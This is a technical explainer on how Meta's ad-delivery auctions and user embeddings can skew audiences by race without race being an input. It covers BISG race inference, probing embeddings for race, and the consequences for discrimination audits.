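# How ad delivery can act on race without observing it, and what this means for audits that infer race

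## Ad delivery, user embeddings and inferred race

Advertising platforms such as Facebook and Instagram decide who sees an ad in two stages. In the first, called targeting, the advertiser describes an audience, such as adults living within 15 miles of Charlotte, North Carolina, or the people on a customer list. In the second, called ad delivery, the platform chooses which members of that audience see the ad. An audience can easily include a million people while the budget pays for ten thousand views, so much of the selection happens during delivery. Meta, which owns both platforms, uses machine-learning models to make this selection.

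Public concern about discrimination began with targeting. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, bought housing ads that explicitly excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". Meta has since barred advertisers for housing, jobs and credit from targeting by age, gender or ZIP code (the US postcode), but those rules do not cover delivery. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) bought job ads on Facebook and aimed them all at the same audience. In the most extreme results, ads for lumber work reached a group that was 72% white, and ads for taxi companies reached a group that was 75% Black. US law forbids discrimination in advertising for housing, employment and credit. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) warns that a platform may break that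 law if it steers such ads by a protected status or by a proxy, meaning a variable that carries information about the status and can stand in for it.

### How the auction picks a viewer

Each time a user is about to reach an ad slot, Meta gathers the ads whose targeting covers that user and runs an auction among them. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, write the score that decides the auction as

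$$\text{total value} = \text{advertiser bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality}$$

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, such as a click. The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely this user is to produce that result. Ad quality is a score based on things like sensational wording and how often people hide the ad. The ad with the highest total wins the slot. Advertisers generally give Meta a budget and let it bid for each user, so Meta's models control all three terms and the advertiser sees none of them.

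Suppose an employer's bid for a job ad comes to $5 a click. The model predicts a 2% chance of a click from one user and 1% from another, so the ad is worth 10 cents in the auction for the first user and 5 cents in the auction for the second. Quality adds 2 cents to each. If the best rival ad is worth 9 cents in both auctions, the job ad wins the first with 12 cents and loses the second with 7, so only the first user sees it. Across a million people, a modest difference between two groups' average predicted click rates can visibly skew the audience toward one group.

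The prediction draws on a person's behaviour on and off Facebook, the content of the ad and the time of day, according to *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), a Meta white paper on its delivery system. In 2019, Ali and colleagues recorded that Facebook defined the estimated action rate by how users in general responded to an ad and put the personal prediction under "quality and relevance". The labels have since changed, but the total still includes a prediction about the individual. Meta's *Bidding*, a developer page updated in December 2025, still describes delivery as an auction but gives no formula.

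Competition between advertisers, as well as prediction, can skew ad delivery. Rival advertisers may bid more for some people than for others, and an ad with a small budget then loses the more expensive viewers. Ali and colleagues ran identical ads with different daily budgets and found that the share of men in the audience fell from over 55% at the lowest budgets to under 45% at high ones. An auditor who finds an ad reaching mostly white users therefore cannot conclude from that alone that a model has learned patterns related to race.

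### Embeddings, and what it means to condition on race

These predictions do not use race as a named input. For housing, employment and credit ads in the US and Canada, Meta says it tries to find and remove model inputs that use self-reported protected characteristics or whose names suggest such a characteristic. The remaining inputs include a large amount of data on people's behaviour.

A raw log of everything a person has seen, clicked and hidden is awkward to feed into a model, so engineers compress it into a user embedding. This is a fixed-length list of numbers that one model computes from the person's record and other models use in place of the record. The individual numbers have no labels such as "likes sport", but together they give each person a position, and people with similar records tend to be close together. With an embedding of only two numbers, two people who click on much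 the same ads might be at (0.8, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2), and someone whose clicks have little in common with theirs at (0.1, 0.9). If Black and white users click, on average, on somewhat different things, their positions will also differ on average, even though nobody entered race and neither number represents it. Any prediction that a later model computes from these positions can then differ by race as well.

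Meta describes one such embedding in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). It was trained on clicks, is recomputed daily, and excludes any input that directly contains or derives from a protected attribute. The stated aim was an embedding that does not "directly" contain such information, but leaving out an attribute does not remove the inputs that correlate with it. Meta acknowledges in the white paper that its user summaries "are likely to have some correlation" with demographics, but does not quantify it. It adds that behaviour also responds to things unrelated to demographics, such as the time of day or the news.

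Such a model could condition on race in two senses. In the strict sense, race is one of its inputs, so two users with identical records and different races can get different predictions. Nothing in Meta's descriptions suggests that its delivery models do this. In the looser sense, the model's outputs differ between racial groups much as they would if race were an input, because the other inputs carry the same information. The dispute about ad delivery concerns the looser sense, which is hard to define precisely because the outputs could follow more than one version of "race".

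### True race and inferred race

In this literature, "true race" means the race a person reports, typically on a voter registration form. Facebook's reports to advertisers break down an audience by age, gender and location but not by race, so auditors have had to get that information elsewhere. A few US states publish voter files that include race. Ali and colleagues used North Carolina's, which covers about 7.6 million voters, 93% of whom gave their race as Black or white.

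"True" race here means self-reported race rather than inferred race. Voter files include only registered voters. Ali and colleagues targeted only people who reported being Black or white, and they note that delivery may be skewed for other groups in ways they do not report. Perceived race also matters for discrimination. Airbnb, for example, has people label the race they perceive from users' names and photos, because a host who turns a guest away over race is reacting to a perception. Self-reported race is a reasonable measure for ad delivery, because no person looks at the user before the auction runs, but it is one of several possible measures.

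Where no file records race, analysts infer it. Regulators met the problem long before ad auditors did: most lenders outside the mortgage market may not collect borrowers' race, as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* explains, yet the Bureau needs race to check those lenders for discrimination. Its standard tool is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. BISG starts from the racial make-up of everyone who shares a surname and then updates it by where the person lives. For race $r$, surname $s$ and place $g$:

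$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r')}$$

Here $P(r \mid s)$ is the share of people with that surname who belong to group $r$, and $P(g \mid r)$ is the share of group $r$ who live in that place. Both come from census tables. The denominator sums the same product over all groups, so the probabilities add up to one.

In a hypothetical population of only Black and white people, 40% of those with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. Six in every 10,000 Black people and two in every 10,000 white people live in a certain ZIP code.

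| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Share of the group living in the ZIP code | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| Product | 0.00024 | 0.00012 |
| Probability after dividing by the sum | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The surname alone suggested that the person was white, but adding the address reverses the estimate. If the same person moved to a ZIP code where the rates at which Black and white people live there were swapped, the estimated probability of being Black would drop to 18%, even though the person's self-reported race would not have changed.

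The multiplication assumes that, within a racial group, surname and place of residence are independent. Bayes' rule calls for the share of people *with that race and that surname* who live in the place, but BISG uses the share for everyone of that race. In an example from *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, the assumption fails if knowing the names of two white voters helps to predict where they live. Historically Polish and Italian neighbourhoods suggest that it sometimes does. According to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), Greengard and Gelman have analysed the resulting bias and proposed replacing the assumption with joint counts of surname and location from state voter files.

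Audits also use BISG in a way its designers did not intend. The method yields probabilities, which researchers usually add up over many records to estimate a group's make-up. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates*, which applies BISG to claimants in Washington State, notes that the method is not designed to assign a race to an individual record, and omits results for American Indian and multiracial workers because BISG estimates them less reliably. An ad auditor, however, has to upload a list of individuals and decide whom to label Black and whom to label white. Auditors commonly apply a label to anyone whose probability is above a cut-off of, say, 50%. The person in the table is then labelled Black, as is everyone else with that surname in that ZIP code, although one in three of them is white.

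### The claim

An auditor who infers race has only the inferred labels, so working out how labelling errors distort the audit requires an assumption about whether ad delivery follows inferred or true race. In section 4.3 of *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) assume that the algorithm decides "on the basis of true race". They also assume that skew in delivery is independent of inference error, so that BISG's mistakes have no bearing on who in the audience sees the ad. In support, they point to Meta's reliance on user embeddings, since embeddings reflect behaviour and behaviour correlates with race.

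A little notation pins this down. Let $R$ be the race a person reports and $B$ the race BISG assigns. Delivery follows true race if, among people with the same $R$, the label $B$ makes no difference to who sees the ad:

$$P(\text{shown} \mid R, B) = P(\text{shown} \mid R)$$

Delivery follows inferred race if the right-hand side is $P(\text{shown} \mid B)$ instead. Consider a Black woman whose surname and address lead BISG to label her white. If delivery follows true race, an ad skewed against Black users reaches her as rarely as it reaches other Black users. If delivery follows inferred race, it reaches her as often as it reaches white users. A real system may fall between these two cases.

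They adopt the claim as a simplifying assumption. In the same section they write that delivery algorithms probably do not use race explicitly but "may have models that have learned proxies of race". In discussing their limitations, they call the assumption "partially supported by existing implementations", with Meta's embeddings as the example. Their experiments do not test the assumption, because they check their audit method on simulated ads whose delivery they programmed to follow true race.

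The inference has some merit, because BISG uses only surname and address, while an embedding can summarise years of activity that doesn't depend on a person's surname. But showing that embeddings correlate with race is not enough, since BISG's output does too. The claim requires embeddings to track self-reported race in the cases where surname and address mislead, and behaviour may be least informative in those cases. A Black family in a mostly white suburb probably sees and clicks many of the same local ads as its neighbours. If so, the embedding and BISG could misclassify the same people.

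The embedding that Timmaraju and colleagues describe is also only indirect evidence about ordinary ad delivery, because it is an input to the Variance Reduction System, Meta's tool for evening out who sees housing ads. That system learns from counts of viewers by race, which Meta estimates with BISG. Meta says the user features involved are a subset of those it already uses to deliver housing, employment and credit ads, so it is reasonable to expect similar information in the main delivery models, but this is an inference. Neither publication reports how well an embedding predicts race, whether self-reported or inferred.

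The remaining questions are whether delivery follows true race more closely than it follows a guess from surname and address, and what an audit gets wrong in each case. If delivery follows true race, every mislabelled person in the auditor's audience reduces the measured difference between the groups, so the audit understates the skew. If delivery follows the same guess as the auditor, mislabelling does not reduce the measured difference, and an auditor who corrects for such a reduction will overstate the skew.

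## Finding out how much race the behavioural data carry

Delivery can follow true race only if information about race passes from people's behaviour into the numbers that Meta's models use. Computer scientists expected this long before Meta described its embeddings. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork and colleagues (2011) discussed "redundant encoding", in which a system ignores a protected attribute but its other data contain the same information, so deleting the attribute changes little. Advertising was one of their examples. They thought it very possible that months or years of online activity would reveal a person's demographic group, and that deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from Facebook's data would almost surely not hide which users are gay. They were warning of a risk and did not measure it. Measuring it has to start from the particular data that go into an embedding.

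### From a click to an embedding

Section 3.3 of the paper by Timmaraju and colleagues describes a model that Meta builds and runs, which they call a user summarization model. It has a two-tower design, in which one neural network processes information about the user, another processes information about the ad, and their outputs are combined only near the end.

1. Engineers collect records of ads that people have seen. Each record has a label, which is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not.
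2. They drop every input that directly contains a protected attribute or that derives from one.
3. The user tower turns the remaining facts about the user into a vector. The ad tower does the same for the ad.
4. A third network combines the two vectors with data on the user's past interactions with the ad, and predicts the chance of a click.
5. Training adjusts all three networks to bring the predictions closer to the labels.
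6. Once training ends, Meta needs only the user tower. It runs the tower every day, so that new users get an embedding and existing users get a fresh one, and stores the results for use when an ad slot comes up.

Training on clicks can bring race into the vector. In the simplest two-tower model, the predicted chance of a click is $p = \sigma(u \cdot a)$, where $u$ is the user's vector, $a$ is the ad's vector and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. After an impression with label $y$, training moves the user's vector by

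$$\Delta u = \eta\,(y - p)\,a$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. A click pulls the user towards the ad, and a failure to click pushes the user slightly away. Because a network computes $u$ from the user's data, training makes this change by adjusting the network's weights, which also moves everyone with similar data. Meta's third network is more elaborate than a product of two vectors, but clicks shape the user tower in the same general way.

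Suppose Black users click on ads for certain hair products more often than white users do. The tower predicts those clicks better if it gives the likely buyers similar vectors, and it can identify them from the pages they follow and the ads they have clicked on. Step 2 does not prevent this, because the ID number of a page for alumni of a historically Black college is neither a race field nor derived from one. *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) cites earlier research that called this effect "overlearning", meaning that a model encodes information its training objective does not require.

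There is an upper limit on how much race an embedding can hold. If $X$ is a user's full record, $E$ the embedding that the tower computes from it and $R$ the user's race, then

$$I(R; E) \le I(R; X)$$

where $I$ stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Compression can lose information about race but cannot add any. What the tower keeps depends mostly on whether it helps to predict clicks. If Black and white users clicked on the same ads at the same rates, training would have little reason to separate them, however different the rest of their records looked.

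This embedding is an input to the controller that adjusts bids in the Variance Reduction System (VRS), so evidence on Meta's ordinary ranking models has to come from a separate series of engineering publications.

### What the ranking models use

*Scaling User Modeling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's SUM system. Meta runs hundreds of ads ranking models, and none has the time or memory to process a user's whole record during an auction. A few large user models therefore process the records and pass the ranking models embeddings of each user, usually two vectors of 96 numbers each. The user models' inputs include counts, such as how often a user clicks on a particular page, and ID numbers, such as those of pages. A standard ranking model handles fewer than 300 of these ID-type inputs about the user, and SUM takes far more. SUM trains on clicks and on conversions, which are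 the purchases or sign-ups an advertiser wants. The part of SUM that processes ads gets no information about the user except the embeddings. The engineers chose this restriction so that the user tower, the part that produces the embeddings, would have to supply most of the description of the person.

A newer system, *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), represents each user as a time-ordered list of actions. Each entry records the action's time and type, the item involved and where in Meta's apps it happened. In experiments, the lists ran from 500 to 5,000 actions, and an even mix of ad views and conversions gave better predictions than either alone. A large model condenses thousands of these events into a vector of 2,048 numbers, which it updates when the user does something valuable to advertisers, mainly converting. During the auction, a smaller model combines that vector with recent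 actions and details of the ad. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) gives clicks, views and purchases as examples of the events. Meta credits this design, together with other model changes, with raising conversions by 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook.

Two features of LLaTTE bear on race. First, the engineers attach to each action a description of the item's content, generated by language models and similar systems. Two people who clicked on ads for different gospel concerts have no item in common, but the descriptions let the model treat their clicks as alike. Xiong and colleagues found that a deeper model gained much more with these descriptions, and that without them it mostly memorised patterns of ID numbers. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025) got a comparable result for gender in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*. They asked 630 people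 which film genres they associate with men and with women. Algorithms that combined the answers with users' film ratings guessed gender better than algorithms that used only the ratings.

The large model also has to summarise a person before it receives any information about which ad is up for auction. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the summary keeps only long-range signals that are useful for ads in general. It will probably lose an interest that matters for one product but keep a broad difference in taste that affects how a person responds to music, food, clothing and news. If racial differences in behaviour are broad in this way, this design would preserve them, but nobody has reported testing that.

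Xiong and colleagues also list "demographics" among the user inputs, but do not say which ones. Meta (2025) gives more detail about GEM, its Generative Ads Recommendation Model, which helps to train hundreds of smaller ads models. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) still describes GEM as the foundation model behind ads on both platforms. According to the 2025 account, GEM learns from what people do with ordinary posts as well as with ads, and its inputs include age and location. Location matters for an audit because a model that picks up information about race from where people live will tend to misjudge the same people as BISG does. But these accounts concern ads in general, and the models behind housing, employment and credit ads may carry less information about race because their inputs are restricted.

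| | VRS user model | SUM | LLaTTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | User data without protected attributes or anything derived from them | Counts and ID numbers, such as clicks on a page | Demographics, summary counts and a long list of actions |
| Training labels | Clicks | Clicks and conversions | Clicks and conversions |
| What comes out | A user embedding | Usually two vectors of 96 numbers | One vector of 2,048 numbers |
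| When Meta updates it | Daily | At each user request | After high-value events, mainly conversions |
| What uses it | The VRS controller | Hundreds of ads ranking models | Meta's flagship ads ranking model |

Behaviour can also affect a prediction without passing through a stored embedding. GEM's designers keep a user's full behaviour sequence available throughout the model, because compressing it into a compact vector can lose useful signals. Meta (2026) describes a live ranking model that processes a user's long behaviour sequence once per request and applies the result to every candidate ad. Each person may also have several embeddings. *Mosaic* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of Meta user models in which one specialises in things like the sports a person has liked, another in counts such as likes per day, and another in sequences, such as an interest in mixed martial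 arts that leads to wrestling and then to jiu-jitsu. Training discourages overlap between their embeddings. Mosaic serves recommendation at Meta generally, and Zheng and colleagues do not present it as an ads system, but if the ads models work similarly, a test of any single vector will understate how much information about race the whole set carries.

### How to test an embedding for race

The standard test is a probe, a small model that someone trains to predict an attribute from a finished embedding. If it succeeds on people who played no part in its training, the embedding carries information about that attribute. A common choice is logistic regression:

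$$P(\text{Black} \mid e) = \sigma(w \cdot e + b)$$

Here $e$ is a person's embedding. The tester fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on, say, 80% of the sample and tests the probe on the rest. With 2,048 weights and only a few thousand people, a probe can match its training data closely by chance, so only the result on the held-out people counts. The labels have to be true race, because a probe trained and scored on BISG labels would measure how well the embedding reproduces BISG.

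**Accuracy and the base rate.** Raw accuracy can mislead when one group is much larger than the other. In a hypothetical test set of 8,000 white and 2,000 Black people, a rule that labels everyone white is right 80% of the time. A probe that correctly labels 78% of the white people and 80% of the Black people is right only 78.4% of the time, even though it separates the groups well. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the success rates for the two groups, which gives 79% for the probe and 50% for the rule, the same as guessing. Another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen Black person a higher score than a randomly chosen white person. Random guessing also gives an AUC of 50%.

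Even 50% can be too easy a benchmark, because a person's home state alone is slightly predictive of race. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) examines software that redacts race from police reports before a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges. It trains logistic regressions to predict race from reports with different amounts of information removed, then compares the results with what a prosecutor could guess without reading the details. Redaction brought the predictions close to that baseline but could not bring them down to chance, since a prosecutor who knew only the state would still guess differently for Mississippi than for Idaho. For an embedding, the natural baselines are the person's location and the BISG estimate.

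**Calibration.** Among people to whom a probe gives a 70% chance of being Black, about 70% should be Black. A tester checks this by sorting people into bands by predicted probability and comparing the prediction with the actual share in each band. Calibration often fails when a probe moves to a population with a different racial mix. If the share of Black people was $\pi$ in training and is $\pi'$ in the new population, and the groups are otherwise alike in both, the correction is

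$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose the tester trained the probe on equal numbers of Black and white people, and it gives someone a 67% chance of being Black, or odds of 2 to 1. In a population that is 20% Black and 80% white, those odds should be multiplied by 0.25, which lowers them to 1 to 2 and the probability to 33%. This correction does not change the order in which the probe ranks people, so the probe's AUC would not reveal the error in the original probability.

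People click on ads for local shops and follow local pages, so an embedding probably reveals much about where they live. A probe can therefore learn which parts of Charlotte are mostly Black, and it will then do well on other people from Charlotte and badly in Ohio. Auditors can test for this by holding out whole places as well as individuals, for example by training on some counties and testing on others. Reporting the AUC within single ZIP codes also helps, because location can contribute very little there. A poor result in new places does not show that delivery is free of racial skew, since a delivery model could still use racial information that works only locally. It would suggest that the embedding contains more information about neighbourhoods than about individuals, in which case the probe's errors would resemble those of BISG.

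**Information beyond BISG.** For an auditor who infers race, the useful question is how much the embedding adds to the surname and address. The tester fits two models, one with only the BISG probability $b$ and one with both $b$ and the embedding $e$, and compares them on held-out people:

$$\text{gain} = L(b) - L(b, e)$$

$L$ is the average log loss, a penalty that grows as a model gives a lower probability to the race a person actually reports. A gain of zero means the embedding adds nothing. In the earlier worked example, a third of the people with the same surname and ZIP code were white, and BISG could not distinguish them from the rest. If a probe can, the embedding holds information about true race that the auditor's labels lack. The probe's success rate among people whom BISG mislabels should be reported separately, because the claim by Imana and colleagues depends on those people.

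A failed probe is only weak evidence that the embeddings carry no information about race, because logistic regression looks for a single direction along which the groups differ, and a large ranking model can use more complicated patterns. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that ad delivery uses it. Outside auditors can't currently run these probes because Meta does not give advertisers its user embeddings. Meta could run them on a sample of users who volunteer their race.

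### What researchers have recovered from behaviour

The best-known result on race is from Kosinski and colleagues (2013). In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, they used data from over 58,000 volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes and answered detailed questions about themselves. They compressed each person's Likes into a shorter list of numbers and fitted regressions to that list, which is almost the same as probing an embedding. The model distinguished African Americans from Caucasian Americans in 95% of cases, Democrats from Republicans in 85%, and gay from heterosexual men in 88%.

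The 95% is an AUC, which measures how often the model ranks a pair of people correctly, not the share of individual labels that would be right. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, an AUC of 95% means that a cut-off midway between the groups labels about 88% of each correctly. In the population of 8,000 white and 2,000 Black people, that cut-off would label 1,760 Black people and 960 white people as Black, so about 35% of those labelled Black would be white.

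The result shows that people's Facebook Likes can contain a great deal of information about race. Its relevance to today's ad delivery is less certain. A Like was a public statement of taste, often about a musician or a television programme, whereas Meta's ads models learn from a mixture of views, clicks and purchases, many of them trivial. Kosinski and colleagues also compressed the Likes without an advertising goal, while Meta trains its embeddings to predict responses to ads, and that training may discard some of the information the Likes contained. The accuracy figure also does not measure how much the Likes would improve a prediction of race already based on each person's name and address.

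Other work on behavioural data occasionally covers race. The survey *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* mentions a study that inferred race, age, gender, education and income from the browsing histories of 250,000 users, but gives no accuracy for race. Recent studies of recommender systems mostly test gender and age, which the standard public datasets include. In *RAID*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained three common types of recommendation model, then used a small neural network to try to recover users' attributes from the embeddings. They trained that network on 80% of the users and tested it on the remaining 20%, rotating the groups five times.

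| Dataset | Users | Gender: balanced accuracy (chance is 50%) | Age in three bands: balanced accuracy (chance is 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M (film ratings) | 6,040 | 70–75% | 57–62% |
| LFM-2B (music listening) | 19,972 | 62–68% | 33–34% |
| Last.fm-360K (music listening) | 130,046 | 71–73% | 54–58% |

None of these models was trained to predict gender or age, but in most cases the embeddings still carried some information about them. The amounts are moderate, well below what the figure for Likes might suggest, and they vary in ways that would have been hard to predict. Embeddings from the LFM-2B data carried some information about gender and almost none about age, while those from another music dataset carried information about both. A result for gender is therefore a poor guide to the result for race, even on the same platform.

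Feng and colleagues also tested ways of removing an attribute from an embedding, and one of their results shows why removal needs to be checked. An existing method trains the recommendation model against a second model that predicts the attribute. After this training, on one model with the Last.fm-360K data, a new classifier could recover gender with a balanced accuracy of 98%, up from 72% before. Feng and colleagues describe this kind of training as unstable. Meta drops inputs instead, but only a new probe would show whether that works. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, showed that personal attributes can be inferred without access to embeddings, from the lists of items that a system recommends. They give gender, age and occupation as examples.

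*How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) found that substantial error remained even when machine learning used the full electronic health records of over 7.7 million patients to predict their race. Machine learning that used only names and addresses predicted race better than BISG did, mainly because it was better at identifying members of minority groups. Adding the rest of the health record improved the predictions very little. This is evidence against the assumption, made by many writers on algorithmic fairness, that race becomes almost perfectly predictable once a dataset is rich enough.

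This study comes closer than the work on Likes to what an ad auditor needs to know, because it measures what a rich record adds to a name and an address. But its health records are further from advertising than Likes are. A diagnosis or a blood test depends much less on culture than a choice of music does, so clicks may well add more than health records did. The study also shows that BISG does not extract everything a surname and an address reveal about race, so a delivery model could track true race more closely than BISG even if its embeddings held little beyond location and similar data.

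No one appears to have published a test of how well Meta's user embeddings predict race. The closest evidence comes from an experiment that Timmaraju and colleagues ran for another purpose. The controller in the Variance Reduction System adjusts bids using a person's embedding and the direction of an ad's current imbalance, but not the person's race. In a two-week test on live traffic, the better of two versions cut the share of housing ads with a large racial imbalance by 54%. That reduction would have been unlikely if the embedding were unrelated to race, because the controller would have had no basis for adjusting bids differently by race. However, Meta measured the imbalance with BISG, so the experiment shows only that the embedding is related to inferred race. Because BISG infers race partly from where people live, an embedding that recorded little more than each person's neighbourhood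 might have worked just as well.

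## Working out how far delivery follows race it never sees

If an embedding carries some information about race, predictions that depend on it will tend to differ between racial groups. The size of the difference depends on how well the embedding separates the groups and on what makes people click. The auction then uses these predictions to decide which ads people see, and it can turn a small difference in predictions into a much larger difference in views.

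### From an embedding to a predicted click

Suppose an audience contains only Black and white users. Let $p$ be the share who are Black, and let $\pi(e)$ be the probability that a user with embedding $e$ is Black. Black users click on a certain ad at rate $c_1$ and white users at rate $c_0$. Assume for now that click rates depend only on race, so two Black users with very different embeddings are equally likely to click. Real click rates also vary within each race, but the assumption isolates what a model can do with race alone.

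A well-trained model that has the embedding but not the person's race predicts the average click rate among users with that embedding:

$$f(e) = c_0 + (c_1 - c_0)\,\pi(e)$$

The average prediction for Black users therefore differs from the average for white users by $c_1 - c_0$ times the difference between the two groups' average values of $\pi$. To find those averages, write $R = 1$ for Black users and $R = 0$ for white users. At each embedding a share $\pi(e)$ of the users are Black, and the average of $\pi$ over the whole audience is $p$, so

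$$E[\pi \mid R=1] = \frac{E[\pi^2]}{p}, \qquad E[\pi \mid R=0] = \frac{p - E[\pi^2]}{1-p}$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\frac{E[\pi^2] - p^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\pi)}{p(1-p)}$$

The model reproduces this fraction of the difference in click rates. The fraction is 0 if the embedding is unrelated to race, because $\pi$ then equals $p$ for everyone, and 1 if the embedding identifies everyone's race.

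Suppose half the audience is Black, and $\pi$ is 0.9 for half the users and 0.1 for the rest. The variance of $\pi$ is 0.16 and $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, so the fraction is 0.64. If Black users click 2.05% of the time and white users 1.95%, the model predicts 2.04% for users whose $\pi$ is 0.9 and 1.96% for users whose $\pi$ is 0.1. Those predictions average 2.032% for Black users and 1.968% for white users. The predicted difference is therefore 0.064 percentage points, compared with a real difference of 0.1 points.

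Someone who guessed race from this embedding would be right 90% of the time, yet less than two-thirds of the difference would remain. At 80% accuracy, 36% would remain, and at 60% accuracy, only 4% would. Researchers predicting race from Facebook Likes obtained an AUC of 95%, which would preserve about 65% of the difference in an evenly split audience if each group's scores followed a bell curve of the same width.

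When clicks depend on other things as well as race, the shortfall has a more general form. Let $Y$ be 1 if a user would click and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{gap in click rates} - \text{gap in predictions} = \frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y, R \mid E)]}{p(1-p)}$$

The covariance measures how much race and clicking still vary together among users with the same embedding $E$. If they do not vary together, the predictions reproduce the whole gap, however poorly the embedding identifies race.

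Analysts who use BISG face the same kind of shortfall. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) restates a result from *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) that the covariance between outcome and race, among people with the same surname and address, determines the error. In North Carolina's voter file, the real gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters was 54.6 percentage points, but the most popular BISG-based method estimated it at 24.1.

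### Why deleting the race field changes little

Suppose engineers had given the click model a race field as well as the embedding. In the example, the model would have predicted 2.05% for every Black user and 1.95% for every white user, and the embedding would have had no effect. If the engineers then delete the field and retrain the model, training puts weight on the embedding because it is the best remaining predictor of clicks. The gap between predictions for Black and white users is then 64% of what it was with the race field.

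This is the redundant encoding that *Fairness Through Awareness* warned about. The best-known case is redlining, which means refusing financial services to particular neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or people of colour. The paper adds that the group can be a minority in the neighbourhood, as long as its share there is higher than in the population as a whole. Its point about gay users drew on a study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from his male friends' preferences.

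An embedding can combine many weak clues. Suppose each clue applies to 60% of Black users and 40% of white users, and that the clues are unrelated within each group. In an evenly split audience, one such clue reproduces 4% of the difference in click rates between the groups. Ten reproduce 30%, and a hundred reproduce 93%. No single clue looks much like a proxy for race, so an engineer reviewing the inputs one at a time would find little to remove. Meta says it looks for inputs whose names suggest a protected characteristic, but this would miss them too. Dwork and colleagues warn that the user, the ad network and the advertisers may all be unaware of such an encoding.

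But real clues overlap. Someone who follows one gospel singer is more likely to follow another, so the second follow adds less information about race than the first. A hundred real clues would usually reproduce less of the difference than a hundred independent ones. In the study of health records, race remained hard to predict even from millions of full records, so even a very long history may not always get close to 100%.

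### How the auction enlarges a small difference

If the advertiser bids $5 a click, the earlier predictions of 2.04% and 1.96% make the ad worth 10.2 cents in the auction for users with the first kind of embedding and 9.8 cents for the rest, leaving aside ad quality. The difference is only about 4%, and its effect on the audience depends on the best rival ad.

If that rival is always worth 10 cents, the ad wins every auction for the first kind of user and none for the second. It reaches 90% of Black users and 10% of white users, although the two groups click at nearly the same rate. Rival bids usually vary, which narrows this gap. The table shows the gap if the best rival ad is equally likely to be worth any amount within a range. Its last column shows the gap if race itself were an input, which would make the ad worth 10.25 cents for Black users and 9.75 cents for white users.

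| Value of best rival ad | Black users who see the ad | White users who see the ad | Gap | Gap with race as an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 cents | 90% | 10% | 80 points | 100 points |
| 9 to 11 cents | 58% | 42% | 16 points | 25 points |
| 5 to 15 cents | 51.6% | 48.4% | 3.2 points | 5 points |

In the second and third rows, the embedding reproduces 64% of the gap that race would have produced, as it did for predictions. In the first row it reproduces 80%, because against a fixed rival bid, each prediction leads to either a win or a loss. The formula for predictions is therefore only a rough guide to delivery. The more tightly rival bids cluster around the ad's own value, the more a small difference in that value affects delivery, and outsiders can't see how tightly the bids cluster.

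Chawla and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*, trace this effect to the rule that the highest bid wins the slot. In their example, Alice and Bob have similar qualifications but belong to different ethnic groups, and two job ads compete to reach them. The first advertiser bids slightly more than the second for Alice and slightly less for Bob, so Alice sees only the first ad and Bob only the second. If the second job is much better, Alice loses a lot over a trivial difference in bids. In auction data from Yahoo's search engine, Chawla and Jagadeesan found that pairs of users whom advertisers valued almost identically often saw very different ads.

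Other auction rules would reduce the effect. If each ad won with probability proportional to its value, the ad in the first row of the table would reach 50.5% of users with the first kind of embedding and 49.5% of the rest. That rule performs badly with many bidders, because many low bids together can leave a high bid little chance of winning. Chawla and Jagadeesan designed an alternative that kept over 90% of the value of a highest-bid auction across a wide range of settings. But these rules can't remove a difference that was already in the predictions. A follow-up paper, *Individually-Fair Auctions for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search* (2022), notes that click rates reflect users' own preferences, so otherwise similar people may have quite different click rates.

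The example shows that who sees an ad can be heavily skewed even when the racial difference in clicks is very small. It doesn't show how often this happens on Meta, though Ali and colleagues found skewed delivery there that advertisers had not asked for.

### Two readings of the claim

Imana and colleagues write that Meta's algorithm is "likely closer to conditioning on true race than on BISG-inferred race". This could mean only that embeddings predict true race better than BISG does or, more strongly, that among people of the same true race, the BISG label makes no difference to who sees the ad.

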